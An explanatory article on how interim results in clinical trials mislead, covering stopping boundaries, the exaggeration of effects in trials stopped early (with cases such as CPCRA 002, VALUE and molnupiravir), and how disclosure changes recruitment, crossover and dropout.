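# Disclosure of Interim Results and Operational Bias in Clinical Trials and Technology Development

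## What interim results are and why they mislead

Interim results are results that researchers calculate while a study is still running. In a clinical trial, they help a committee decide whether the trial should continue, and patients, doctors, investors and rival companies would often like to see them too. They are unreliable because an early figure can differ greatly from the final one by chance alone. If people learn the early figure, they may act on it during the rest of the study, which can distort the final figure as well. Medicine has dealt with this problem the longest and has the most detailed rules about it. Technology companies, including AI developers, face a related question when they announce progress or test findings before the work is complete.

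### A trial in outline

Suppose a company has a new drug that may prevent strokes. It recruits 2,000 people with high blood pressure, and a computer randomly assigns them to two groups of 1,000. One group takes the drug. The other, the control group, takes a placebo, an identical pill with no active ingredient. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, health and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from either the drug or luck. The trial is double-blind, which means that neither the patients nor their doctors know who takes which pill. (In an open-label trial, they do know.) The company is the trial's sponsor, which means it is responsible for the trial and pays for it.

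The endpoint is the outcome the researchers count, here a stroke within three years. If 80 people on the drug and 100 on placebo have a stroke, the rate in the drug group is roughly 0.8 times the rate in the control group. That ratio is the hazard ratio, and a value below 1 favours the drug when the event is harmful. Some trials instead report a relative risk, which compares the proportions of people who had the event. The two are close when the event is uncommon.

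An interim analysis is a look at these numbers before the three years are up. Somebody has to look, since the drug might be causing strokes, or might work so well that it would be wrong to leave a thousand people on placebo. *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a University of Washington statistics lecture, describes a trial of the drug AZT in pregnant women with HIV. When results were in for 363 of a planned 636 births, 40 infants in the placebo group had the virus, against 13 in the AZT group. A data monitoring committee (DMC), typically three to nine outside experts, reviews the interim results and advises the sponsor whether to continue. Its members see unblinded data, in which they can tell the groups apart. The sponsor and the doctors should see at most pooled data, with both groups added together.

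### Two kinds of harm

Early looks at data do damage in two ways, the first of which is statistical bias from repeated testing. A researcher who keeps testing the data as they accumulate, and stops when the results look good, will find false effects and exaggerate real ones. Statistical methods can correct this bias because it follows from chance and from a plan the researchers wrote in advance.

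The other is operational bias, in which people who know or guess the interim results change how they conduct the study. A doctor who has heard that the stroke drug looks good may enrol different patients, or read a borderline brain scan differently. Fleming (2018) recounts in *Data Monitoring Committees* that the steering committee of LIGHT, a trial of an obesity drug, recommended ending the trial after the sponsor released early figures. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines, covers both kinds of harm in its draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft recommends special methods of testing and estimation for the statistical kind, but calls the effects of knowledge on behaviour "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for".

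Every correction below assumes that the trial keeps producing data in the same way after an interim look as before it. Under that assumption, a statistician can calculate how often chance will produce a misleading result. If the look itself changes who enrols or how doctors judge outcomes, the assumption fails, and nobody knows by how much.

### Why early estimates swing

Interim results mislead mostly because they are based on few events. In a trial with two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio (the typical size of the chance error in that estimate) is about 2/√D, where D is the number of events so far in both groups together. Precision therefore depends on the number of events, such as strokes or deaths, and a trial with thousands of patients may still have few of them. If two treatments are equally good, the observed hazard ratio after 58 events will fall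 between 0.60 and 1.67, 19 times in 20. After 260 events, that range narrows to 0.78 to 1.28.

Those are the event counts at the first and last looks of CPCRA 002, a trial of two HIV drugs, didanosine (ddI) and zalcitabine (ddC), in patients whom the standard drug had failed or made ill. According to NIAID's *Clinical Alert* (1993), a notice to doctors from the US institute that funded the trial, 230 patients received ddI and 237 received ddC. The endpoint was disease progression or death. Fleming gives the counts at four looks, and subtracting each count from the next gives the number of events added between looks.

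| Date of look | Events so far, ddC / ddI | Ratio of rates, ddC to ddI | New events since the last look, ddC / ddI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1991 | 39 / 19 | 2.08 | 39 / 19 |
| 7 November 1991 | 66 / 50 | 1.41 | 27 / 31 |
| 13 February 1992 | 91 / 77 | 1.20 | 25 / 27 |
| 21 August 1992 | 130 / 130 | 1.00 | 39 / 53 |

In August 1991 ddC looked twice as bad as ddI. The ordinary 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) began at 1.25, above the value of 1 that would mean no difference. Every later batch of events favored ddC. When follow-up ended, NIAID counted 150 events on ddC and 156 on ddI, with 87 and 100 deaths respectively, and concluded that ddC was at least as good. Fleming, Sharples and colleagues (2008), in *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility*, point out that anyone who applied the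 standard interval at either of the first two looks would have wrongly declared ddC inferior. The DMC used wider intervals that allow for repeated looks. Its August 1991 interval began at 0.88, below 1, so the trial continued.

A large trial is no protection. VALUE compared two blood pressure drugs, valsartan and amlodipine, in more than 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease. Fleming and colleagues set its interim and final figures side by side:

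| Outcome | To August 2000, valsartan / amlodipine | Relative risk | To December 2003, valsartan / amlodipine | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 178 / 141 | 1.25 | 841 / 818 | 1.02 |
| Heart attacks | 102 / 76 | 1.33 | 369 / 313 | 1.17 |
| Strokes | 124 / 92 | 1.34 | 322 / 281 | 1.14 |
| Hospital stays for heart failure | 104 / 112 | 0.92 | 354 / 400 | 0.88 |
| New diabetes | no data | – | 690 / 845 | 0.81 |

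The early gap of 37 deaths, out of 319 in total, is about 2.1 standard errors, which would pass the usual test of significance. Yet after August 2000 there were about 663 deaths on valsartan and 677 on amlodipine, so the later data show no sign of the early excess. The diabetes result, which favours valsartan, did not exist at the interim look.

Chance may not be the only explanation in VALUE, because a drug's effect in the first two years may differ from its effect over five. Early data can also differ from later data for other reasons. DeMets and Lan (1994) note in *Interim Analysis* that the first patients to enrol are not always representative of those who follow. Random assignment may not yet have balanced the groups when there are few patients, and staff may still be learning the protocol. Records also arrive late. In ACTG 019, a trial of AZT in people with HIV but no symptoms, the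 DMC met in August 1989 with data from May, which showed that 31 people on placebo and 8 on the lower dose had progressed. Two weeks later, Fleming's updated counts were 38 and 17. The benefit was still clear, but the months missing from the first report had added 7 cases on placebo and 9 on the lower dose.

Some early differences between groups turn out to be real. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs for irregular heartbeat in heart attack survivors, and most doctors already trusted these drugs. At an early look, after 22 of an expected 425 events, one group had 19 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests and the other had 3. The committee had chosen not to know which group was which, and it let the trial continue. Seven months later, the group with more events had 35 of 48, and it was the group taking the drugs. Ignoring all early data would have led to more deaths here, so statisticians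 looked for rules that let a committee look often but stop only on strong evidence.

### Correcting for repeated looks

Tests of this kind use a z-value, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a drug does nothing, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, and researchers by convention accept that risk of a false positive. The risk is 5% if they test once, at the end, but it rises with each additional test along the way.

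Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how much repeated looks inflate the false-positive rate. With two equally spaced looks at the 5% level, a useless drug has an 8.3% chance of reaching significance at least once. With five looks the chance is 14.2%, and with ten it is 19.3%, by the University of Washington's figures. Five independent experiments would give 22.6%. The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, but the rate still approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

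The obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. McPherson showed in 1974 that ten looks keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% if each uses a threshold of 1.07%, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock generalised this to a constant stopping boundary, a strength of evidence fixed in advance that an interim result must reach before a trial stops. For five looks, the boundary is a z-value of 2.413 each time. The drawback is that a drug with a final z-value of 2.2 fails, though it would have passed without the interim looks. A trial needs 21% more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, by the University of Athens calculation, and Pocock later advised against the method.

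In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls at each later look. At look k of K, the critical value is a constant times √(K/k). For five looks, the constant is 2.040.

| Look | Share of the data | Critical z-value | Two-sided p-value needed | Chance so far of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | 0.000005 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 0.0012 | 0.1% |
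| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 0.0084 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 0.0226 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 0.0414 | 5.0% |

The last column shows how the boundary restores the 5%. The early looks use almost none of the permitted error, which leaves nearly all of it for the final analysis, where the critical value is close to the ordinary 1.96. The boundary requires about 3% more patients. The early gap in deaths in VALUE was 2.1 standard errors, with about a fifth of the eventual deaths recorded, and would have been far below the 4.562 in the first row.

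O'Brien and Fleming assumed equally spaced looks, and committees meet when their members can. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, with 3,837 patients, used the boundary in its first years, and its committee stopped the trial almost a year early, at the sixth of seven planned looks, when z reached 2.82 against a critical value of 2.23. Critics noted afterwards that the meetings had not fallen at equal intervals of data. That led Gordon Lan and David DeMets to the idea of alpha spending (alpha is the permitted false positive rate). Instead of fixing the boundary, the researchers fix in advance how much of the permitted error they may have used up by the time a given fraction t of the data is in. A common choice, for each of the two directions, is

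α(t) = 2 × {1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)},

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The function is zero at the start and 2.5% at t = 1, which makes 5% for both directions together.

Each critical value depends on the timing of the look. In the University of Washington's worked example, the researchers plan for 200 deaths and the committee first meets after 58, so t = 0.29. The function permits an error of 0.003% by then, which puts the critical value at 4.00. By the next meeting, after 110 deaths, the total permitted error has risen to 0.25%, and the statistician finds that a critical value of 2.81 uses up exactly the increase. At the end the critical value is 1.97. The committee doesn't need to fix the number of meetings in advance. It could try to abuse this by meeting more often when the result nears the boundary, but DeMets and Lan report that with the usual functions the effect on the error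 rate is very small.

DeMets and Lan also warn against treating the boundary as an automatic rule. The committee for the heart attack trial debated at length before stopping it, partly because stopping early would leave unclear whether patients should take the drug for five years or only three.

### Why results announced for their size are too large

A stopping boundary limits how often an ineffective drug passes, but it does not correct the estimated effects in trials that pass, which are too large on average. This happens because only results above a threshold are announced, and a result is more likely to exceed the threshold when chance has inflated it.

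The size of the exaggeration follows from a short calculation. Let θ be the true effect in standard errors. The observed z equals θ plus a chance error ε, which has a standard normal distribution. Someone announces the result only if z exceeds a threshold c, that is, only if ε exceeds c − θ. Write φ for the normal density. The average of ε over the cases that pass is the integral of xφ(x) from c − θ upwards, divided by the probability of passing, 1 − Φ(c − θ). Since the derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), the integral is just φ(c − θ). So

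E[z | z > c] = θ + φ(c − θ) / (1 − Φ(c − θ)).

For a weak effect, θ = 1, and the usual threshold, c = 1.96, φ(0.96) is 0.252 and the probability of passing is 0.169. Their ratio is 1.49, so the average announced value is 1 + 1.49 = 2.49, about two and a half times the truth. With θ = 2 the average is 2.77, or 1.4 times the truth, and with θ = 3 it is 3.27, or 1.09 times. Exaggeration is therefore worst when the study is small or the effect is slight, as is usually the case early in a study. A stricter threshold increases the exaggeration in the results that pass.

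When the stopping rule is fixed in advance, statisticians can correct the estimate as well as the test, and the ICH draft tells sponsors to plan for this. If a company publishes a figure simply because it looks good, the figure is harder for outsiders to correct, because they don't know c or how many less flattering figures came before it.

### Molnupiravir

Molnupiravir, an antiviral pill for Covid-19, is a useful example because the counts at each stage are public. The MOVe-OUT trial compared the pill with a placebo in unvaccinated adults who were at high risk of severe illness but not in hospital. The endpoint was hospitalisation or death within 29 days. The plan scheduled an interim analysis for when half of the 1,550 intended participants had reached day 29, according to the trial's main publication, *Molnupiravir for Oral Treatment of Covid-19 in Nonhospitalized Patients*.

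On 1 October 2021 the manufacturer, MSD (2021), known in the United States as Merck, announced that molnupiravir had cut the risk by about 50%. The result had crossed its stopping boundary (a one-sided p-value of 0.0012 against a required 0.0092), and recruitment ended on the committee's advice. By then about 90% of the planned participants had joined. On 26 November, MSD (2021) reported a 30% reduction based on all the data.

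The drop from 50% to 30% understates how much the later data differed, because the final figure includes the interim data. Subtracting the interim counts from the final counts gives the results for people added after the cut-off. *FDA Introductory Remarks* (Farley, 2021), part of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slide set, gives the same breakdown with enrolment dates.

| Participants | Molnupiravir | Placebo | Relative risk |
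|---|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis (enrolled 7 May to 5 August) | 28 of 385 (7.3%) | 53 of 377 (14.1%) | 0.52 |
| Everyone | 48 of 709 (6.8%) | 68 of 699 (9.7%) | 0.70 |
| Later participants only (6 August to 2 October) | 20 of 324 (6.2%) | 15 of 322 (4.7%) | 1.33 |

Among the later participants, the pill did worse than placebo by 1.5 percentage points. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so these data alone are compatible with a small benefit, no effect, or some harm. Deaths followed the same pattern. At the interim analysis, there had been none in the pill group and eight in the placebo group, but afterwards there was one in each.

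Selection could explain most of this difference. Suppose the true reduction was 3.0 percentage points, as in the full data. The standard error at the interim look was about 2.3 points, so θ is 1.32, and the boundary corresponds to c = 2.36. The formula then gives an average of 2.9 standard errors, or 6.5 points, for results that cross the boundary, close to the observed 6.8. When a trial of a modestly effective drug crosses that boundary halfway through, the drug will typically appear about twice as effective as it is.

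Selection explains why the first half of the trial looked too good, but not why the second half looked bad, so something else probably changed. A later FDA review (2023) found that the rate of hospitalisation and death stayed fairly stable in the molnupiravir group while it fell in the placebo group. *The pill of recovery; Molnupiravir for treatment of COVID-19 patients*, a review article, reports that more participants had a low viral load at baseline. Existing immunity may also matter. In Farley's slides, the benefit appears only among people without antibodies at enrolment (39 of 541 were hospitalised or died on molnupiravir, against 64 of 520 on placebo), while people with antibodies did well in either group. Operational bias is an unlikely explanation, since the trial was double-blind and the announcement came one day before the last enrolment date.

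Thorlund, Sheldrick and colleagues (2022), in *Making Statistical Sense of the Molnupiravir MOVe-OUT Clinical Trial*, calculated that a difference this large between the trial's two halves would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This somewhat overstates the case, because the calculation treats the first half as an ordinary sample, when the trial could stop early only if that half showed a large benefit. Their stronger objection is that MSD treated the interim analysis as definitive, though the protocol stated that recruitment would continue to the planned total even after a positive finding. The interim analysis was a valid test of whether the drug beat placebo, but the full data give a better estimate of how much it helped. Under the ICH draft, sponsors should now report both analyses.

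Thorlund and colleagues also describe an Indian trial of the same drug that followed much the same course. The interim announcement reported 7 hospitalisations in the molnupiravir group and 23 in the control group. Among the 477 patients added afterwards, there were 2 and 3 respectively. They doubt that the company could have gathered the interim data as fast as it said, so the case deserves less weight.

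### How large is the error across many trials?

In a systematic review published in *JAMA* in 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a treatment's relative risk were 0.80 in the other trials, a 20% reduction in risk, it would be about 0.57 in the stopped trials, a 43% reduction.

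The main objection is that the comparison group, trials that run to the end, is also selected, because these are trials in which luck did not push the early result past the stopping threshold. Their average effect is therefore too low, which makes the gap between the two groups wider than the exaggeration in the stopped trials.

In a set of identical trials, each has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and one interim look at half-time. A trial stops early if its test statistic exceeds 2.796, the O'Brien-Fleming critical value for a two-look trial. By the selection formula, about 31% of the trials stop early, and these overstate the effect by 50% on average. The rest run to completion and understate it by 11% on average. Someone who used the completed trials as the standard would conclude that the stopped ones exaggerate the effect by 69%.

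In the same example, the two errors cancel exactly in an average of all the trials weighted by number of patients. A reviewer who pools every trial of a treatment therefore has no reason to exclude those that stopped early, and would underestimate the effect by doing so. A doctor or investor who has only one stopped trial to go on should still expect the true effect to be smaller than the announced one.

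## How knowing the results changes what people in a trial do

People's reactions to interim results are harder to correct for than chance, partly because different reactions bias the final result in opposite directions. A placebo patient who obtains the new drug elsewhere makes the drug look weaker than it is, while a healthy patient who quits the placebo group can make it look stronger. The net effect in a given trial depends on who learns the results and how they can respond.

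Blinding limits how people can act on interim results. In a double-blind trial, a doctor who hears that the new drug is doing better cannot treat the two groups differently unless side effects reveal which patients are receiving it. But the doctor can still stop enrolling patients, and the sponsor can still alter or end the trial.

### The pace of recruitment

Doctors and patients accept random assignment while there is equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Early figures can end that uncertainty long before the evidence justifies it. Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto ran a trial of radiotherapy before surgery for rectal cancer and routinely gave the participating doctors the interim data. According to Fleming and colleagues, the early figures suggested no benefit, and the trial ended with only 125 patients. The investigators wrote in 1977 that the lack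 of any early trend in survival had caused the trial to "die a natural death".

The trial was too small to distinguish a useful 25% reduction in the hazard of death from no effect. Even if all 125 patients had died, 95% of such trials of a useless treatment would give a hazard ratio between 0.70 and 1.42. The investigators nevertheless searched their data afterwards and claimed a benefit for patients with Dukes' C tumours (cancer that has reached the lymph nodes). A later British trial found no benefit in that subgroup or overall. The doctors' early impression was therefore right, and by losing interest they spared some patients pointless radiation. But their loss of interest also led to a false claim about the subgroup and the need for a second trial to answer the question properly.

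Losing interest in a trial does more harm when the treatment works but the early results are poor. If a treatment works and the trial has a 90% chance of detecting the effect (its power), there is still a 15% chance that treated patients will be doing no better than controls after a tenth of the data is in, and a 7% chance after a fifth. Doctors who stop enrolling patients at that point are in effect applying an unplanned stopping rule. *The effects of releasing early results from ongoing clinical trials* (Ventz, Bacallado and colleagues, 2021) simulated patients who refuse to join a trial when its reported chance of benefit falls below some level. When that level was high, trials of effective drugs sometimes closed for lack of patients, and their power fell.

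Releasing interim results can also speed up recruitment. QUARTZ, a trial in patients whose lung cancer had spread to the brain, tested whether doctors could safely omit whole-brain radiotherapy. By mid-2010 it was close to failing for lack of patients. Its leaders decided, before they had seen any results, to show investigators the data on the first 151 patients. Nankivell, Stephens and colleagues (2011) report in *Releasing interim results from a randomised clinical trial* that recruitment rose from an average of 7.3 patients a month to 10 over the following year. There was no comparison group, and recruitment in a struggling trial is likely to improve somewhat anyway, so the release may not explain the whole increase.

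The two trials suggest that the same kind of result can have opposite effects. In the Toronto trial, radiotherapy was added to surgery, and a doctor who saw no early benefit could leave it out. In QUARTZ, radiotherapy was already widely used and doctors had been reluctant to withhold it without randomised data, so inconclusive figures gave them a reason to keep testing.

### The kind of patient who enrols

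Slow recruitment delays a trial and makes its results less precise, but does not by itself favour either treatment. Interim results can also change which patients join. ISIS-2 tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, in more than 17,000 people with heart attacks. In 1987 its steering committee, the group directing the trial, published a half-page report that streptokinase reduced early deaths when patients received it within four hours of their first symptoms. *Bias introduced after looking at study results*, an essay on the Testing Treatments website, reports that some doctors were not persuaded and kept randomising these patients as well as those who arrived later. Doctors who were persuaded would presumably have randomised only the later arrivals, and the more doctors did so, the more the trial's results would have reflected late rather than early treatment.

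Whether such a shift causes bias depends on the comparison. Suppose the stroke drug from the first section is useless. Before any news gets out, the trial enrols 1,000 people whose risk of a stroke is 12%. Afterwards doctors keep their sickest patients out, and the next 1,000 have a risk of 6%. If half of each batch takes the drug and half takes placebo, both groups have 60 strokes from the first batch and 30 from the second. The comparison is fair because the mix of patients changed in both groups at the same time, but the result now describes a healthier population. If the drug did work, but better in sicker patients, the measured benefit would be smaller than the benefit in the population the trial was meant to study.

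Now suppose that the trial also changes its allocation ratio after the news, and gives the drug to three quarters of the second batch.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, 12% risk | 60 of 500 | 60 of 500 |
| Second batch, 6% risk | 45 of 750 | 15 of 250 |
| Both batches | 105 of 1,250 (8.4%) | 75 of 750 (10.0%) |

The useless drug appears to cut strokes by 16%, because more of the people who took it came from the healthier batch. Borrowing controls from an earlier period creates a larger error. If everyone in the second batch took the drug and the researchers compared them with placebo patients from the first, the drug would seem to halve the risk. An analyst can correct the first error by comparing the groups within each batch and then combining the two comparisons, provided the date of the change is known. This correction doesn't work for borrowed controls, because nobody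 in the second batch took placebo.

### Crossover and adherence

Crossover occurs when control patients switch to the treatment being tested before the trial ends. It tends to follow good news about a drug that patients can get, as in a kidney cancer trial that let control patients switch to sorafenib after early results came out. The trial then compares patients assigned to the drug with a control group in which some patients also took it.

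In the simplest case, a fraction c of control patients receive the full effect of the treatment. The control group's average outcome then moves a fraction c of the way towards the treated group's, so a true difference of δ between the groups is measured as (1 − c)δ. In the stroke trial, if 30% of the controls get the drug from the start, the control group has 94 strokes instead of 100, and the difference shrinks from 20 to 14.

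The chance error in the difference is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. To detect the smaller difference as reliably as the original one, the trial needs a new size n′ for which (1 − c)√n′ = √n, which gives

n′ = n / (1 − c)².

The last column below shows what happens if a trial that started with an 80% chance of detecting the effect keeps its original size.

| Controls who get the full effect | Share of the true difference that remains | Sample needed | Chance of detecting the effect at the original size |
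|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.23 times | 71% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.56 times | 61% |
| 30% | 70% | 2.04 times | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 4 times | 29% |

Poor adherence in the treated group has the same effect. If a fraction d of treated patients stop early enough to lose all benefit, the remaining difference is (1 − c − d)δ, so 20% crossover with 10% of treated patients stopping also doubles the required sample size. Patients usually switch partway through and get only part of the benefit, so the loss is smaller than the table shows.

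Leaving the crossover patients out of the analysis does not solve the problem. People who seek out a new drug may be sicker or better informed than the rest, and without them the control group no longer resembles the treated group. Crossover is particularly dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one, because making the groups more alike can produce a false success. Crossover can also hide harm in a safety study.

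### Other treatments and the judgement of outcomes

A doctor who believes the control patients are getting the worse treatment may compensate by monitoring them more closely or giving them additional drugs. If the extra care works, the measured difference between the groups shrinks, much as it does with crossover. Fleming and colleagues warn that this can happen even after recruitment and the assigned treatment have finished, because patients still receive other care and researchers are still assessing outcomes. They describe this as a risk but don't estimate its size.

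People who judge outcomes can push the result the other way and exaggerate the drug's benefit. Deciding whether a blurred scan shows a small stroke leaves more room for opinion than recording a death. Suppose that in an open-label version of the stroke trial, each group has 30 doubtful scans, and a neutral reader would call 15 of the 30 strokes. A reader who expects the drug to work might call 12 strokes in the drug group and 18 in the control group, which would add 6 strokes to a true difference of 20.

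Researchers who treat patients can also form an impression of the results without a leak. Testing Treatments notes that they may see which patients do well and then promote a different outcome, an earlier time point or a convenient subgroup. Such an impression is far less useful to them if they don't know which treatment each patient is receiving.

### Patients who leave

Some patients drop out when they hear that the other group is doing better. The trial loses their data, and the result becomes biased if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Standard survival methods use the outcomes of similar patients who stayed to estimate what would have happened to those who left. In the simulation by Ventz and colleagues, the usual estimate of median survival was too low when patients with a good prognosis were more likely to quit after discouraging news, and too high when patients with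 a poor prognosis were more likely to quit.

In the stroke trial, suppose 200 of the 1,000 placebo patients leave at the start, and their risk of stroke is 5%, compared with 10% for the whole placebo group. The remaining 800 have 90 strokes, a rate of 11.25%. The drug group's rate is 8%, so the benefit appears to be 3.25 percentage points instead of the true 2. If leavers switch to the drug but the trial continues to count their strokes, the apparent benefit shrinks instead, as in the crossover calculation. A trial may have both kinds of leavers, and if it loses touch with them, the researchers may never learn why they left or what happened to them.

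### Decisions by those in charge

A sponsor or steering committee can redesign or end a whole trial at once, whereas doctors and patients affect it one case at a time. ADAPT, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tested whether either of two painkillers, celecoxib and naproxen, could prevent Alzheimer's disease. In December 2004 another trial showed that celecoxib raised the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. ADAPT's steering committee then examined its own interim data and stopped the whole trial. It also reported concerns about naproxen, which earlier randomised trials had not linked to cardiovascular harm.

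According to Fleming and colleagues, the DMC disagreed with the decision, and the excess of cardiovascular events on naproxen was entirely consistent with chance. The announcement nonetheless turned many people against the drug. Fleming and colleagues firmly advocate confidentiality, and their account of the disagreement rests on a personal communication. Still, the committee could have stopped celecoxib because of the outside trial alone, whereas the interim data led it to raise an alarm about naproxen. With the trial over, the researchers could no longer check whether that alarm was justified in the way they had planned.

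A less drastic decision can also damage a trial. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, an essay in *PLoS Medicine*, describes a hypothetical trial that measures improvement in heart failure. Results from another trial show that a related drug prolongs survival but does little for heart failure, so the sponsor of the first trial considers making survival its main endpoint. If the trial's statistician takes part in that decision and already knows that survival looks good in the interim data, nobody can be sure that the sponsor would have made the same change if survival had looked bad.

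If researchers testing a useless drug choose between two unrelated endpoints halfway through, picking whichever looks better, the chance of falsely declaring a benefit at the end rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. Outsiders cannot correct for an informal choice as they could for a planned one, and even an honest change looks suspicious. Trial leaders who have not seen the interim results can make changes in response to outside evidence without raising that suspicion, which is one practical reason to keep the results from them.

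### A comparison of two cancer research groups

The best-known attempt to compare policies, rather than describe a single trial, is by Green, Fleming and O'Fallon (1987). They compared two organisations that run cancer trials, one with monitoring committees and limited access to interim data, the other without. The organisation without committees had more trouble with recruitment and with premature reports. In a later lecture, Fleming gave figures for two groups that fit this description, the North Central Cancer Treatment Group (NCCTG) and the Southwest Oncology Group (SWOG), with ten trials each.

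| | NCCTG, only committees saw interim data | SWOG, access not restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment declined | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Reached full recruitment | 8 | 6 |
| Stopped early, appropriately | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped early, inappropriately | 0 | 2 |
| Final results contradicted early publications | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

If the twenty trials were otherwise alike, a split as uneven as 0 against 5 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The gaps in the other rows are small enough to be due to chance. But the trials were not otherwise alike. The two organisations differed in their doctors, hospitals and statisticians as well as their policy, so in that sense the study has a sample of only one organisation for each policy.

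The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of confidentiality from the effect of having a committee. A committee that follows a stopping boundary would prevent hasty closures and premature claims even if every investigator could see the data. Only the decline in recruitment points fairly directly to the effect of doctors knowing the results, as the paper argued when it recommended limiting access. The comparison is useful evidence that the effect is real, but a poor basis for estimating its size in a modern trial.

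### Trials that survived news from elsewhere

Doctors and patients sometimes hear strong results from another trial of the same treatment while their own is still running, which offers a partial test of how people react to such news. In July 1994 the company Syntex had results from trial 1654, which tested the antiviral drug oral ganciclovir in people with HIV. The drug appeared to cut disease from cytomegalovirus (CMV), an infection that can cause blindness, by more than half. A similar trial, CPCRA 023, had a year left to run, and its interim data looked quite different. Fleming and colleagues report the counts.

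| Trial and date | CMV disease, ganciclovir / placebo | Relative risk | Deaths, ganciclovir / placebo | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntex 1654, July 1994 | 76 of 486 / 72 of 239 | 0.45 | 109 / 68 | 0.71 |
| CPCRA 023, July 1994 | 40 of 646 / 23 of 327 | 0.87 | 58 / 23 | 1.27 |
| CPCRA 023, July 1995 | 101 of 662 / 55 of 332 | 0.92 | 222 / 132 | 0.83 |

One reason for the gap may be that Syntex had ophthalmologists examine patients' eyes regularly and counted disease without symptoms, while CPCRA 023 counted only disease with symptoms. The DMC feared that placebo patients would not stay on placebo for another year. It recommended a letter to patients, their doctors and ethics boards that summarised the Syntex findings and stated only that the 023 results "did not support the conclusions found in the Syntex study". CPCRA 023 continued to its planned end and showed no meaningful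 reduction in symptomatic disease.

The death rates show why a short letter was wise. In July 1994, the death rate in CPCRA 023 was 27% higher on ganciclovir, and reporting this in the letter could have frightened patients off the drug. A year later, the rate was 17% lower on ganciclovir. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The North American trial of betaseron, a drug for multiple sclerosis, faced the same problem in 1998, when a European trial reported that the drug slowed the progression of disability. Patients in both trials had secondary progressive disease, a later stage in which disability steadily increases.

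| Trial and date | Disability progressed, betaseron | Disability progressed, placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, October 1998 | 38.9% | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| North American, October 1998 | 119 of 631 (18.9%) | 57 of 308 (18.5%) | 1.03 |
| North American, February 2000 | 227 of 631 (36.0%) | 106 of 308 (34.4%) | 1.07 |

The North American trial's data monitoring committee wrote to investigators that their trial would still add a great deal to what the European trial had shown, but it released no data. Some people had predicted that doctors and patients would refuse to continue. They did continue, and the trial finished on time with no sign that the drug helped.

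Crossover could make an effective drug look ineffective, so a null result after publicity deserves some suspicion. Crossover is unlikely to explain the results of these trials, however, because the North American data already showed no benefit before the European announcement, and the CPCRA data showed at most a slight benefit before Syntex's announcement.

Fleming and colleagues use both trials to argue that a committee has little need to release data when outside news disturbs equipoise. The trials also count against the stronger fear that news of a large benefit will inevitably ruin a trial, because enough participants stayed after hearing highly significant results in favour of the drug. However, both trials compared the drug with a placebo, so patients could not be sure they were missing out on it. Both committees could also offer reassurance that doctors had reason to believe, because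 only the committees had seen the data.

### How often does this happen?

Case histories establish that interim results can change behaviour and show how it happens. They are weak evidence of how often it happens, because a trial that leaks without consequence is less likely to be written up. They also don't show what would have happened without the disclosure. Stephens, Langley and colleagues (2014) note in *Interim results in clinical trials* that a quarter to a third of all trials fail to recruit enough patients, so some of those that faltered after a disclosure would have faltered anyway. Few trials release interim results, because opinion against it is so strong, and those that do may be unusual. QUARTZ, for example, released its interim results to avoid being closed.

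The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane, 2017) reviewed 162 texts on whether committees should share interim results. Of these, 129 gave their authors' views, 27 were guidelines and 6 were surveys of people who run or oversee trials.

*Publishing interim results of randomised clinical trials in peer-reviewed journals*, one of two reviews that compare interim publications with final ones, covers 58 trials with comparable figures. The effect was smaller in the final report in 39 of them, including 11 where it was at least 20% smaller, and it was at least 20% larger in 3. Either selective publication of good early results or crossover between treatment groups after publication would produce this pattern, so the review cannot measure operational bias.

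*Bias Associated With Publication of Interim Results of Randomized Trials*, by Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, compared 72 pairs of interim and final publications that reported the same main outcome. The conclusion became weaker in 6 pairs, became stronger in 5 and stayed the same in the other 61. More troubling, of 158 trials that had published interim results and had enough time to finish, only 90 had published final results. Publishing interim results may have kept some of the others from finishing, but researchers often leave trials without interim publications unpublished too, and the review had no comparison group of trials that kept their interim data private.

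The 2021 simulation by Ventz and colleagues is the most systematic recent work, but it had to assume how patients would respond to interim results. They modelled 30 trials in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, with 224 patients each. In one version, every trial published its estimates monthly and patients favoured the trials with better figures. The first trial of an effective drug then filled in about 16 months, compared with 28 when no results were published early. Trials of useless drugs took about three months longer to fill. Estimates stayed nearly unbiased because patients could change only which trial they joined. Bias appeared when the researchers also let patients drop out, and they warn that a changing mix of patients could cause it too.

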